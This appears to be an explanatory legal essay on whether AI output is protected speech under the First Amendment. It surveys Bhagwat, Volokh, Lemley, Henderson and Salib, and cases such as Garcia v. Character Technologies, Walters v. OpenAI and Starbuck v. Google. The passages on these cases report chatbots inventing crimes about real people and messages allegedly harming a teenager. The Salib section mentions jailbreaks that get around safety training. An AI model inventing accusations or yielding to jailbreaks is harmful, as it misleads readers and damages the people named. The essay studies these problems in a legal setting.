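# Ashutosh Bhagwat, Volokh, Lemley, Salib and Wu on whether AI output is protected speech

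## Bhagwat's theory of free speech and what it implies for AI output

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". American legal scholars disagree about whether that freedom extends to AI output, meaning the text, images or sound that a generative AI system produces in response to a prompt. If it does, a state that bans chatbots from giving certain answers has to defend the law in court roughly as it would defend a ban on printing them. Otherwise, legislators can regulate a chatbot's answers much as they regulate any other product.

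Courts have barely addressed whether AI output is protected speech. Lyons (2026) writes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to face the question, in 2025, was "not prepared" at an early stage of the case to hold that a language model's output is speech, and that the parties then settled. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected. So do Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, who rely on the interests of the people who read the output. Peter Salib answers that nobody communicates anything through the output, and Tim Wu would ask whether it works as a tool. The theory of Ashutosh Bhagwat, a free speech scholar at UC Davis, doesn't fully match any of these positions, because he thinks speech requires both a speaker and an audience.

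### Coverage, protection and the possible speakers

Lawyers distinguish between coverage and protection. An activity is covered if the First Amendment applies to it at all, and a covered activity is protected if the Amendment prevents a particular law from restricting or punishing it. Two companies that agree to fix prices have no free speech defence, even though they use words to agree, because the Amendment does not cover their agreement. The Amendment covers a newspaper's report about a senator, but the senator can still win a libel suit if the editors knew the report was false.

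When a law restricts covered speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail. Courts apply an easier test to rules that don't depend on content, such as a limit on loudspeakers at night. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, considers these distinctions essential for AI too, and separates laws aimed at a subject from laws aimed at a viewpoint.

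It is less clear whether the speaker would be the AI system, the company that made it or the person who typed the prompt. Sunstein points out that although AI is not human, restrictions on it may still affect human speakers and writers, or human readers and listeners. Salib (2024) describes two essays that treat AI output as the protected speech of the system's users, and often of its corporate owners as well, a view he opposes.

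### The right to receive speech

One can argue that AI output is protected without finding a speaker who has rights. The Supreme Court recognises listeners' rights, the First Amendment right of an audience to receive speech without state interference. Bhagwat's *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* (2025) recounts the two cases that did most to establish these rights.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court unanimously struck down a federal statute under which the Post Office held back "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee asked for it in writing. It was the first time the Court had invalidated a federal statute on First Amendment grounds. The Court relied on the rights of the addressees rather than those of the foreign senders, who Bhagwat thinks almost certainly had no First Amendment right to mail the material.

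Eleven years later, in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council*, a group of consumers challenged a Virginia law that barred pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. No pharmacist joined the suit, so the Court could reach the merits only if the consumers had their own right to receive the information. The Court held that they did, and then held for the first time that the First Amendment protects commercial advertising.

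Readers of chatbot answers seem to be in much the same position as the addressees in *Lamont*. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that Americans have a right to encounter ideas "regardless of source" and to judge them for themselves. On that view, it hardly matters whether the source is a machine.

### Bhagwat's record on AI

Bhagwat has taken no known public position on whether AI output is speech. His faculty page, UC Davis School of Law's *Ashutosh Bhagwat*, lists books, articles, published briefs and short pieces going back to the 1990s, and none has AI in its title. In *Killing the Messenger*, Bhagwat (2025) defends social media platforms against critics on the left and the right, with chapters on common carriers, gatekeepers, privacy and platform liability, but none devoted to AI. Titles are weak evidence of what a book or article discusses, and a faculty list would miss a remark made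 in a lecture. The faculty page also lists an article with Enrique Armijo, "The Right to an Audience", forthcoming in 2026, which may bear on the question from the speaker's side.

He came close to the subject in a 2023 podcast interview, Discovering Academia's *Ashutosh Bhagwat*, where he described AI as an imperfect tool that platforms use to moderate posts. He also called bots "the equivalent of lying", because they give the impression that many people hold an opinion when they do not. That objection does not easily apply to a chatbot that someone has deliberately opened, knowing what it is. He said platform owners may want to remove bots, but he did not conclude that the government may ban them, and he said it cannot forbid misinformation simply because it is false.

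Anything more specific about his view of AI output is therefore an inference from his general theory.

### The democratic First Amendment

Bhagwat's theory grounds free speech in self-government. He told Discovering Academia that constitutional lawyers disagree about whether rights exist to secure individual autonomy or to control the government, and that he firmly holds the second view. He summed up his first book, *The Myth of Rights* (2010), as arguing that autonomy arguments are "garbage". In *Our Democratic First Amendment* (2020), he treats speech, press, assembly, association and petition as rights that work together to support democratic institutions. He ranks political and cultural speech highest because people use it to work out how they want their government and society to operate. Commercial advertising ranks lower and may deserve some protection or none. He concedes that a majority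 of the current Supreme Court probably rejects this ranking.

Bhagwat's theory leads him to defend *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that freed corporations to spend on election advocacy. He asks whether the government is suppressing political speech and whether corporations contribute to public debate, and answers yes to both. Someone who begins with the speaker may well ask instead why a corporation should have rights at all.

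Given that reasoning, it would be odd for Bhagwat to dismiss an answer about an election merely because no human wrote it. But a corporation has people behind it who want something said, so we cannot infer from his defence of corporate speech how he would treat a contribution to public debate that has no person behind it.

### Expression as a joint activity

Bhagwat is stricter about speakers in his 2025 article on listeners. He starts by asking what the point of speaking would be if no one listened. He sees reasons to doubt that the First Amendment covers expression without an audience, such as keeping a diary or talking to oneself, and cites his own "When Speech Is Not 'Speech'" (2017). He finds the same idea in the Court's test for expressive conduct, under which an act such as burning a flag counts only if viewers are very likely to understand the intended message. The audience need not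 be present or even identifiable, as with people who read Shakespeare and Dickens today.

Bhagwat also argues that if speaking without an audience is meaningless, "so too is listening without a speaker". He criticizes *Virginia Pharmacy* on this ground. The Court said that recipients have rights "where a speaker exists", and assumed that one did. But the pharmacists had stayed out of the lawsuit, and each had an obvious reason not to advertise prices as long as competitors didn't either. Striking down the ban might therefore have done little for any particular consumer.

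For Bhagwat, *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) is a case where the neglect did visible damage. The Court upheld the Fairness Doctrine, which among other things required broadcasters to give airtime to people they had attacked. It declared the rights of viewers and listeners paramount. But broadcasters could avoid the duty by avoiding controversial topics, and the Federal Communications Commission itself later concluded that the doctrine had discouraged controversial programmes. A rule meant to serve listeners therefore probably reduced the programming available to them.

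Bhagwat concludes from these cases that expression is "a joint activity", a form of association between speakers and audiences. He notes that the First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech" without mentioning a right to speak or a right to listen. He places communication between willing speakers and willing listeners at the core of First Amendment law, and argues that coercing one side also coerces the other. When the listener is willing but the speaker is not, the doctrine against compelled speech usually protects the speaker's silence.

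Most of the article deals with the opposite conflict, in which a speaker pursues an unwilling listener. Bhagwat would let the state punish a speaker who keeps addressing an individual after that person has clearly asked to be left alone. His main example is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), about a man who kept sending Facebook messages to a musician he had never met, although she repeatedly blocked him. The Court analysed the messages as threats, but Bhagwat thinks what mattered was that she had made plain she did not want to hear from him. He would not let an objector block speech to the public, because some people in the audience will be willing to hear it.

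Throughout, Bhagwat lets listeners, rather than the state, decide what to hear. Officials may enforce a listener's stated wish, but they may not guess which ideas the listener would rather avoid.

He applies this to the internet in the last part of the article. Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how social media platforms moderate posts. Bhagwat accepts that platforms have editorial rights, and he also objects that the legislators presumed to know what users should see. He prefers a proposal from Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford to let users choose among competing filtering programs, called "middleware". He admits that a law requiring platforms to allow middleware would still burden them, but thinks it might survive a First Amendment challenge. Similarly, he thinks an opt-out for minors or their parents would be better than the European Union's flat ban on using minors'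 personal data to target advertising at them, which may cut off, for example, LGBTQ teenagers from material that helps them. In *Killing the Messenger* he goes further and rejects the model of elite gatekeepers of knowledge as inconsistent with basic First Amendment principles.

All of this concerns posts and advertisements that people or companies wanted others to see. If extended to chatbots, the theory would favour laws that give users control over the answers they get, and count against laws that let the state pick the answers. But extending it this way assumes that the First Amendment covers the answers.

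### A voter asks a chatbot about a ballot measure

Suppose a state forbids AI companies to let their chatbots answer questions about a pending ballot measure in the month before the vote. A voter asks a chatbot what a rent control measure would change and what it would cost the city. Without the law, the chatbot would give her a four-paragraph answer. Bhagwat has not discussed such a case, so the results below are inferences from his theory.

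If nobody is speaking in those four paragraphs, the joint activity has a listener, the voter, but no speaker. The First Amendment would then seem not to cover the exchange, and the state would need only the kind of reason it ordinarily needs to regulate a product.

The result changes if the company speaks through the chatbot. The company trained the system, shaped how it answers and offered it to the public, and the voter wants to hear the answer, so speaker and listener are both willing. The law singles out speech by topic, and that topic, an election, is at the top of Bhagwat's hierarchy, so a court would apply strict scrutiny and very probably strike the law down. The speech would be protected even though the speaker is a corporation, given his view of *Citizens United*. It would also be protected even though the exchange is private and one-to-one, because he lowers protection for such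 speech only when the listener has asked the speaker to stop. If the company is the speaker, a law that forced chatbots to answer questions about ballot measures would also conflict with the doctrine against compelled speech.

The argument is weakest in its claim that the company has said something about this measure, since perhaps nobody there has heard of it. The test for expressive conduct that Bhagwat cites looks for a message that someone intended to communicate, and a general wish to supply useful answers is a weak example of one. He does allow that speakers can address an audience they cannot identify, but a writer such as Dickens knew what he had written.

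The voter could also be considered the speaker, since she wrote the prompt and arguably produced the answer with a tool. If she posts the answer for her neighbours or reads it out at a meeting, she has an audience and the joint activity is plainly there. While she keeps it to herself, she has no audience, and the answer looks like a diary, which Bhagwat doubts the First Amendment covers. The comparison is imperfect because a diary does not respond to its writer. If the company counts as the speaker, the voter is its audience, even if nobody at the company ever reads the prompt. Treating private prompting as speech without an audience therefore assumes that the company is not speaking. Bhagwat is also cautious in his doubt about diaries, and sets the question aside as far from the First Amendment's usual concerns.

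*Lamont* makes the first reading, on which nobody speaks, harder to maintain. Bhagwat accepts that the addressees had rights although the foreign senders almost certainly had none. So the speaker in a joint activity need not have constitutional rights, and an AI system's lack of rights cannot by itself defeat the voter's claim. But *Lamont* does not establish that the chatbot's answer is covered, because the foreign senders were people trying to persuade other people, and nobody doubted that they were speakers. Bhagwat also faults the Court for treating listeners' rights as separate from speakers in both *Lamont* and *Virginia Pharmacy*, so he is unlikely to support the claim that the source of speech is irrelevant.

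His democratic theory gives stronger support to coverage. He argues that popular sovereignty means nothing unless the public, and not the government, controls the content of public discourse. A state that cuts voters off from answers about a ballot measure just before they vote is doing what he most fears from government, whatever produced the answers. In the article on listeners, he applies the idea of a joint activity mainly to people who do not want to talk to each other, and never uses it to let the state block information that a willing listener has asked for. The more natural way to apply his views is probably to identify the company as the speaker and hold the law invalid. That is a guess about how he would weigh two parts of his theory, and the sentence about listening without a speaker remains an obstacle for anyone who thinks that the company has said nothing.

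### The objection from unchosen listening

The voter in the example hears only what she asked about. Some scholars worry about a First Amendment built around such listeners. Calling speech a joint activity can easily lead to treating mutual consent as its core, which makes uninvited speech look suspect. Yet much of the speech that American courts have protected most strongly was aimed at people who had not asked for it, such as the picket sign against race discrimination in *Police Department of Chicago v. Mosley* and the jacket with a vulgar slogan against the draft in *Cohen v. California*. People who hear only what they choose may keep false beliefs unchallenged and never come across an idea that would have changed their minds. Democracy also suffers, because the losing side in a vote needs a real chance to persuade people who would rather not listen. Software could soon filter out every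 unwelcome message before anyone sees it.

Bhagwat anticipates part of this. The right to be left alone does not apply to speech addressed to the public, such as protests and posts, so he expects that even "the most irascible" will regularly meet views they reject. Requests to be left alone would also expire, perhaps after an hour or two in person and after weeks or months online, so people could change their minds. He still concedes that people would meet fewer ideas they dislike and that public discourse might be worse as a result. He credits this point to Erin Miller, an organiser of the symposium for which he wrote the article. He thinks the gain in listeners' autonomy outweighs the harm.

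The reply works well for a street protest, where passers-by see the signs whether they want to or not. It is weaker online, where a post can be available to everyone but never reach the people who filter it out, as the middleware Bhagwat recommends would let them do. With a chatbot there may be no passers-by, since the answer appears only to the person who asked.

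## Volokh, Lemley and Henderson: AI output is protected, but libel suits remain possible

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson base most of their argument on the rights of the person who asks a chatbot a question. Volokh and Lemley are law professors, and Henderson works in both law and computer science. They think the First Amendment probably protects the chatbot's answer even if the software has no rights and nobody at the company meant to say anything in particular.

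Volokh, writing alone, and Lemley and Henderson, in another paper, have also worked out when someone a chatbot falsely accuses could win a libel suit. This is compatible with their view that AI output is protected, since libel law can reach speech that the First Amendment covers.

### The maker, the reader and the writer

Volokh and colleagues concede that an AI program has no self to express. But a company chooses what the program learns from and uses human ratings to encourage some answers and discourage others. They compare the company to a publisher who founds a newspaper to produce reliable reporting, and see no reason it should matter that the company writes algorithms instead of hiring reporters.

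Volokh, Lemley and Henderson are not sure how far this argument goes. Companies do many things that affect what they say, including hiring and firing, and the First Amendment presumably doesn't cover all of them. Often nobody at an AI company has written or even seen the text its model produces. The legal scholar Dan Burk likens AI output to patterns in clouds or the sound in a seashell, where people find meaning that nobody put there. Volokh and colleagues think this comparison understates the human role, since developers design models to produce text that people understand, and a small team can tune a model closely to its own opinions. Still, they would rather not rely on a rule that depends on the amount of human involvement, because it would leave courts drawing unclear lines.

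They consider the user's right to listen the strongest ground for protecting AI output. If free speech serves self-government and the search for truth, it has to serve listeners, who weigh what they hear, as well as speakers. In cases such as *Virginia Pharmacy* and *Lamont*, the Supreme Court has protected advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda largely for the audience's sake. Courts sometimes say that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet readers plainly have a protected interest in reading Machiavelli. So if a state restricted AI output that criticised the government or discussed abortion, readers would lose arguments that might have persuaded them, regardless of who or what wrote those arguments.

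The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig objects that having an audience is not always enough for speech to be protected. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain noncitizens, although some American voters might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh and colleagues answer that *Bluman* rests on special rules about foreigners' part in elections and leaves *Lamont* intact. They also deny that protection based on listeners has to be weak. The Court justified giving advertising less protection on the grounds that advertisers can check their own claims fairly easily and will keep advertising under regulation, but neither seems especially true of most AI output. They accept that a state might require some disclosures from AI companies, because more information helps listeners.

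Users also have a right to speak, and many use chatbots to write things they then publish. Several federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects people who film the police in public, since a recording helps the person who made it say something later. Volokh and colleagues regard a chatbot as a similar tool. A camera isn't human either, and the user chooses the prompt much as the person filming chooses the scene. This argument is strong when someone edits a draft and posts it, but much weaker when someone asks a question out of curiosity and publishes nothing.

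### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The 2025 ruling that Lyons describes came in a Florida case that tested the argument from users' rights. Character Technologies runs an app where people chat with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, blaming its chatbots for the death of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the app heavily and died by suicide in February 2024. According to AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, she sued for negligence and product liability, and framed the case around faulty design to avoid First Amendment scrutiny.

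The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she declined to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech. The settlement meant that no appeals court ruled on the question.

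The reasoning of Volokh and colleagues implies that she was wrong. Setzer could read and understand the messages, and on their account the value of a communication to its reader doesn't depend on what produced it. But she was asking for a reason to call the text a communication at all, and their argument largely assumes that it is one. The case is also much harder for them than a law against criticising the government, because the listener was a child and the claim was that the messages had harmed him.

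Even if the company had won on coverage, it might still have lost the case. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, review how courts have treated words that led to a death or an injury. Publishers usually avoid liability. One court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for showing a deadly species as edible. But a Massachusetts court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who had pressed her boyfriend by text message to go through with suicide. Causation is hard to prove in such cases, and it's unclear whether other courts would follow Massachusetts, especially when the words come from an AI system.

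### Volokh on libel

Libel law has more settled rules, and a hypothetical case helps show how they might apply. A landlord asks a chatbot whether Maria Keller, a bookkeeper who wants to rent a flat, has ever been in trouble. The chatbot answers that she pleaded guilty in 2019 to stealing $40,000 from a church, though there was no theft or plea, and it quotes a newspaper report that doesn't exist.

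In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) mostly tries to fit libel cases over AI output into existing law. In one of the parts of the draft he published on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he begins by giving AI output the same protection as the *New York Times*. The *Times* can still be sued for libel, and so can an AI company, which can't defend itself by saying that none of its employees wrote the accusation. A bookstore's employees don't write the books it sells, but the store is liable if it keeps selling one after learning that it contains a particular libel.

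Fault is the harder problem because the model has no intentions, so Volokh looks for fault in the people who run it. If Keller were the mayor, she would have to prove actual malice, which means that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. As a private person, she would usually need to show only negligence.

When the company designs the chatbot, it almost certainly doesn't know that the chatbot will say this about Keller. But she can write to the company and point out that the quoted report doesn't exist, which a quick search would confirm, and that no court has a record of her plea. Someone at the company then knows about the false claim. Volokh thinks the company could add a filter that checks the model's finished answers and removes this accusation. If it does nothing and the chatbot repeats the claim, the company is publishing a falsehood knowingly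 or recklessly, and even a mayor could win. Volokh relies on *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the Supreme Court found that a newspaper could have acted with actual malice because nobody there listened to tapes that might have contradicted its story.

Such a filter would miss some rewordings and delete some innocent sentences, so Volokh asks only that companies take reasonable steps, and he would not hold a company that does so liable for knowing falsehood. He is also inclined to excuse the company from investigating when its chatbot has accurately repeated a credible source that the subject disputes.

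None of this helps Keller with the first answer, which may already have lost her the flat. For that she would need a negligence claim. *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a later part of the draft, compares such claims to suits over defectively designed products. A court would ask whether the company could reasonably have built a chatbot less likely to invent crimes. Volokh argues in another excerpt, *Large Libel Models*, that a general warning about the chatbot's mistakes would not protect the company, and Keller never agreed to any terms of use. He admits that negligence suits could be costly, partly because lay judges and juries would have to decide which designs are feasible, and he considers whether courts, legislatures or agencies should change the law.

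### Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley on liability

Henderson and colleagues approach the same problem by examining how the systems are designed, and they are less confident that existing law can hold the company liable. They agree that the accusation has been published, because libel law requires only that one person other than the subject be told. If Keller had looked herself up, she would have had no claim. They note that courts in copyright cases have sometimes treated the user, rather than an automatic system, as the one who acts. But they expect courts to count the decision to build and offer the chatbot as the company's own act.

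The wording of the prompt also matters. If the landlord had asked for a story about a thief called Maria Keller, he would have known it was fiction, and if he then passed it on as fact, he would be the one for Keller to sue. A request for evidence that Keller stole the money falls somewhere in between, because the system may be inventing facts to support what the landlord already believes.

The company might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields websites from liability for content that others provide. This defense would probably fail in Keller's case, since no one else provided the accusation. If the chatbot had quoted a false newspaper report word for word, the company would probably be immune and Keller would have to sue the newspaper. Immunity is less clear for systems that look up web pages and paraphrase them. Courts have given Google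 immunity for the snippets under its search results, but a paraphrase can add claims that appear in none of the sources.

Henderson and colleagues see a perverse incentive here. A company that pays people to write model answers and correct bad ones begins to look like the output's author, so working to improve accuracy may weaken its claim to immunity. That work may also be evidence that the company knew about the problem.

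Volokh, Lemley and Henderson ask what an AI company must know to be at fault. Every AI company knows generally that its chatbot sometimes makes things up, but courts applying the actual malice test have usually required knowledge about the particular statement. If courts keep to that, a mayor will rarely win a suit over a falsehood that nobody has reported. The landlord may also avoid liability if he believed the answer and passed it on, which would leave no one liable.

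They find this troubling, and propose dropping the state of mind requirement for AI libel. A company would instead be safe from suit if it had followed standard practices for reducing false statements. One such practice might be a system for handling complaints, though they admit "takedown" is an odd word for text the model generates afresh each time. They oppose strict liability because it could shut down a promising industry. They also worry that broad liability would lead companies to build chatbots that say only nice things about people, or nothing at all, and so hide true reports about, say, a sexual predator.

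This proposal is hard to reconcile with the other paper that Lemley and Henderson co-wrote. The actual malice rule comes from the First Amendment, so if AI output has the same protection as a newspaper, legislators cannot simply abolish the rule for AI. Henderson and colleagues reply that the rule makes less sense for a system without a state of mind. But the rule is meant to keep fear of lawsuits from stifling debate, and they themselves worry about chatbots that stop discussing people, which suggests that this danger remains. Volokh avoids the problem by looking at what people at the company knew, but his approach leaves the mayor without a remedy for the first false answer.

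### Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google

OpenAI won the first of these cases. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia trial court gave judgment for OpenAI in May 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists four facts that the court stressed. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it couldn't open the document, and OpenAI's terms of use warned of inaccuracies. The journalist also had the real complaint and soon recognised the answer as made up. Finally, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Keller's landlord had nothing to check the answer against and might well have believed it, so the ruling gives a company little reassurance in a case like hers.

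Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has got further against Google. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams 2026), a Delaware trial judge refused on July 24 to dismiss his suit. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him. Among other things, it had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer (Claims Journal 2026). Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 answers that Google's AI tools gave between August 14 and October 17 that year, including claims that he had sexually assaulted several women and shot a man in the leg.

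Starbuck has to prove actual malice, since both sides agreed for the purposes of the motion that he is a public figure. He relies partly on a supposed confession, AI output stating that Google had deliberately engineered its AI to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. Judge Adams called the theory sensational but would not rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence, and Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, repeats her word. The supposed confession looks like weak evidence, because a model that generates a false ex-wife and criminal record can generate a false corporate plot in the same way. The output stating that the AI had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users is doubtful for the same reason.

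The letters matter more, and they fit Volokh's theory well, because Google was told and, Starbuck says, did nothing. But the court has not seen them and doesn't know which statements they identified. If they were about an assault allegation and the AI then produced a story about a shooting, Google did not obviously know that the shooting story was false. A filter for known libels would probably have missed it too. A court may therefore have to decide whether it is enough to know that a chatbot keeps inventing crimes about one man. That knowledge falls between the general and the specific knowledge that Henderson and colleagues describe. Starbuck will also have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people responsible for the output had the necessary state of mind.

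He has shown only that his claim is possible, which is all Delaware requires at this stage. Google assumed for the motion that AI output can be defamatory and did not argue for dismissal under Section 230, so the ruling settles neither question. The case goes on to discovery, and no later ruling is known.

Neither Walters nor Starbuck depended on whether AI output is speech. But the actual malice rule exists only because of the First Amendment, so if courts decided that the Amendment does not cover AI output, Google would presumably lose its best defence.

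### Bhagwat and the missing speaker

Volokh and Bhagwat both accept that listeners have First Amendment rights. In a 2025 exchange, they also agreed that unwanted speech to one person deserves less protection than speech to the public. That agreement has little bearing on chatbots, because Keller's landlord and the voter in the earlier example both asked for the answers they got.

They differ over whether a listener is enough. Bhagwat treats speech as a joint activity, so he would want to know who is speaking to the landlord. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar objection, arguing that a falling tree doesn't become a speaker just because someone hears the crash. The examples of Machiavelli and the foreign propagandists don't quite answer this objection, because they were human speakers.

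Volokh and colleagues can answer that the company or the user is the speaker. But it is hard to call a user the speaker of an answer they read in private, as the voter does. That leaves the company, and Volokh and colleagues have the most doubts about treating it as the speaker. Bhagwat's requirement therefore removes the main advantage of their argument, which was that courts would not have to decide whether the company is speaking.

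Libel suits may make that question harder to avoid. Keller's case depends on treating the company as the publisher of the accusation, and a company that is liable for a statement can reasonably ask for a speaker's defences. This would imply that the company is the speaker that is otherwise missing under Bhagwat's theory, but the inference is not certain, because a bookstore can be liable for a book without having said anything in it.

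Bhagwat has no known published view on libel by AI. Henderson and colleagues thank him for comments on a draft of their paper, but they don't report what he said, and the thanks don't imply that he agreed with them.

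## Salib: AI outputs are not protected speech

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a model produces text, images or sound. That includes the AI company, although libel law may treat it as the publisher of a chatbot's answer. He concludes that AI output should get some constitutional protection, but much less than a newspaper article.

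### Why safety laws would target output

Salib, who teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, wants lawmakers to be able to stop AI systems from helping people carry out biological, chemical and computer attacks. He thinks effective laws have to restrict output. Engineers write the rules of an ordinary program, but a language model gets its rules from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model produces coherent text. Nobody can read those numbers well enough to predict what the model will do, so legislators can't simply require safe code or safe training data. They can require companies to test each model's output and forbid the release of any that fails.

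Such laws would also have to cover some less dangerous answers. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training. If a model explains in testing how to make tear gas, someone may later get it to explain how to make a nerve agent. Salib therefore wants a "buffer zone" of restricted output around the worst material.

The buffer would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny because it deliberately restricts more than the most dangerous answers. Courts might instead apply the test from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets the government punish speech that encourages crime only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Salib thinks safety laws would do even worse under that test, since no person intends the dangerous answer and the laws have to work long before any attack is imminent.

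None of this shows that AI output isn't speech, because a law can be badly needed and still restrict speech. Salib's case therefore depends on his claim that AI output has no speaker with rights.

### The system, the company and the user

Salib accepts that AI output may be the system's own expression, if it is anyone's. He disagrees here with Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik, who say that it isn't speech at all, a position that *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) also defends. Salib sees no need to settle whether a model can speak, because it has no constitutional rights either way. A Belgian professor in Belgium has none either, despite being able to reason and contribute to American debate as well as anyone. A federal appeals court has also refused to give First Amendment rights to a talking cat. Courts could one day extend rights to AI systems, but they would then have to decide, for example,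 whether every copy of a model gets a vote.

Salib explains why the company isn't speaking by comparing chatbots with video games, which the Supreme Court protects because developers use them to communicate ideas. In *Papers, Please*, the player inspects passports for a totalitarian state. The developer can include random events, but has to keep them consistent with the game's message. By contrast, the makers of a chatbot want it to discuss almost anything. It can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, although probably nobody at the company has a view on them. It may name Paul as its favourite Beatle when all its makers prefer George, and none of them would consider that a malfunction.

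Companies do influence a model's answers, through human ratings and further training on selected documents. Salib argues that these methods give the model general values, knowledge or style, as parents teach a child to be kind. If the child then says she loves Aunt Jennifer, her mother hasn't said so and may not share the feeling.

The comparison works better for rootworms than for a subject on which a company has decided what its chatbot should say, such as a disputed election. Salib points out that even a model trained to hold Buddhist values would mostly talk about other things. But a court reviewing a law about election answers would presumably look at those answers, and the company might be expressing a message in them. Barthold goes further and argues that *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on social media moderation, protects a company's choice of training data,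 goals and guardrails as editorial control. He rejects the idea, which he attributes to Justice Amy Coney Barrett, that a human must have made an expressive choice about the particular output.

Salib also denies that a company can count as the speaker of AI outputs just because it is incorporated. He reads *Citizens United* as letting corporations assert the rights of the people who make them up, so a company has no free speech claim over words that none of those people are speaking.

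Salib thinks the output isn't the user's speech either, even when the prompt is detailed. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, Betty wrote the haiku, and any mistake in it about the recipe is Betty's. Salib puts someone who prompts a chatbot in Amber's position. If the user reads a slogan the chatbot generated and posts it, she adopts it as her own speech, and the First Amendment fully protects it. But a law that limits what the model may generate doesn't stop her from asking for a slogan or publishing one she has received. Salib makes a small exception for a user who has a chatbot repeat her own words, and suggests that safety laws could exempt such repetition.

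### Weaker protection for listeners and tools

Salib offers two categories for AI output, either of which would give it some protection. In one, the output resembles speech by someone without First Amendment rights, which Americans still have an interest in hearing. He thinks this interest is weak when there is no protected speaker. His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused entry to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal, although the academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him. Salib takes from the case that a "legitimate and bona fide" reason is enough to override such an interest.

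Cass Sunstein objects that *Kleindienst* depended on the government's special power over immigration. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the Court protected a foreign union organiser from deportation over his publications. That was also an immigration case, but the organiser was already in the United States and so had free speech rights. Salib adds *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), in which journalists wanted to interview particular prisoners face to face. The prisoners had no right to give such interviews, and the Court upheld California's ban because some prisoners who had been interviewed had become influential enough to cause disciplinary problems.

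These cases give Salib less support than he needs. *Bridges* shows that a speaker's rights matter even in immigration law, but it doesn't show that listeners have weak rights elsewhere. *Pell* concerned prisons, where courts tend to defer to officials, as they do in immigration cases. *Lamont* involved neither prisons nor immigration, and the Court ruled for the person who wanted to read foreign propaganda. Salib says *Lamont* was about forcing dissidents to identify themselves by asking for their mail. That was part of the problem, but the Court relied on the addressees' own rights.

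Salib's other category is tools for speech, such as loudspeakers or paper. A chatbot fits this category when it corrects someone's spelling or suggests an outline. Laws that restrict tools usually face intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, the law must fit that interest reasonably well, and people must have other good ways to communicate. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Court upheld a zoning rule for adult cinemas because the city was trying to prevent crime, even though officials had to know what the films showed to apply the rule. Salib thinks a safety law could likewise pick out dangerous answers by their content without facing strict scrutiny.

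### A law against pathogen instructions

Suppose Congress bans companies from releasing a model that gives practical instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Because models can be jailbroken, the law also covers instructions for some less dangerous organisms. A company sues after its model fails the test the law requires.

If the output is fully protected speech, a court applies strict scrutiny because the law restricts it by content. Preventing an epidemic is surely a compelling interest, and Salib accepts that a ban on only the worst instructions might survive. Some precedent supports restricting dangerous details even when people write them. According to the Free Speech Center at MTSU's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, a federal judge in 1979 stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the details.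 The ruling is a weak precedent because the government dropped the case after others published the information. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a hit-man manual that the murderer had followed.

The rule about less dangerous organisms is harder to defend. The company could argue that Congress should have banned only the worst instructions, or required better protection against jailbreaks, and the argument might well succeed.

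Under Salib's listener category, the whole law would probably survive, because preventing mass death is a legitimate reason and Congress isn't using it as a pretext. If a court treated the model as a tool, it would look more closely at the buffer. Salib says lawmakers should target material help with making especially dangerous compounds rather than ban answers about chemistry in general. The same reasoning would protect a student who asks how vaccines work, and would probably allow a modest buffer.

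The main practical difference is therefore the buffer. A legislator who wants to ban only the most dangerous instructions might not need Salib's theory. His theory matters more if models remain easy to jailbreak, because a narrow ban would then prevent less harm.

### Viewpoint censorship

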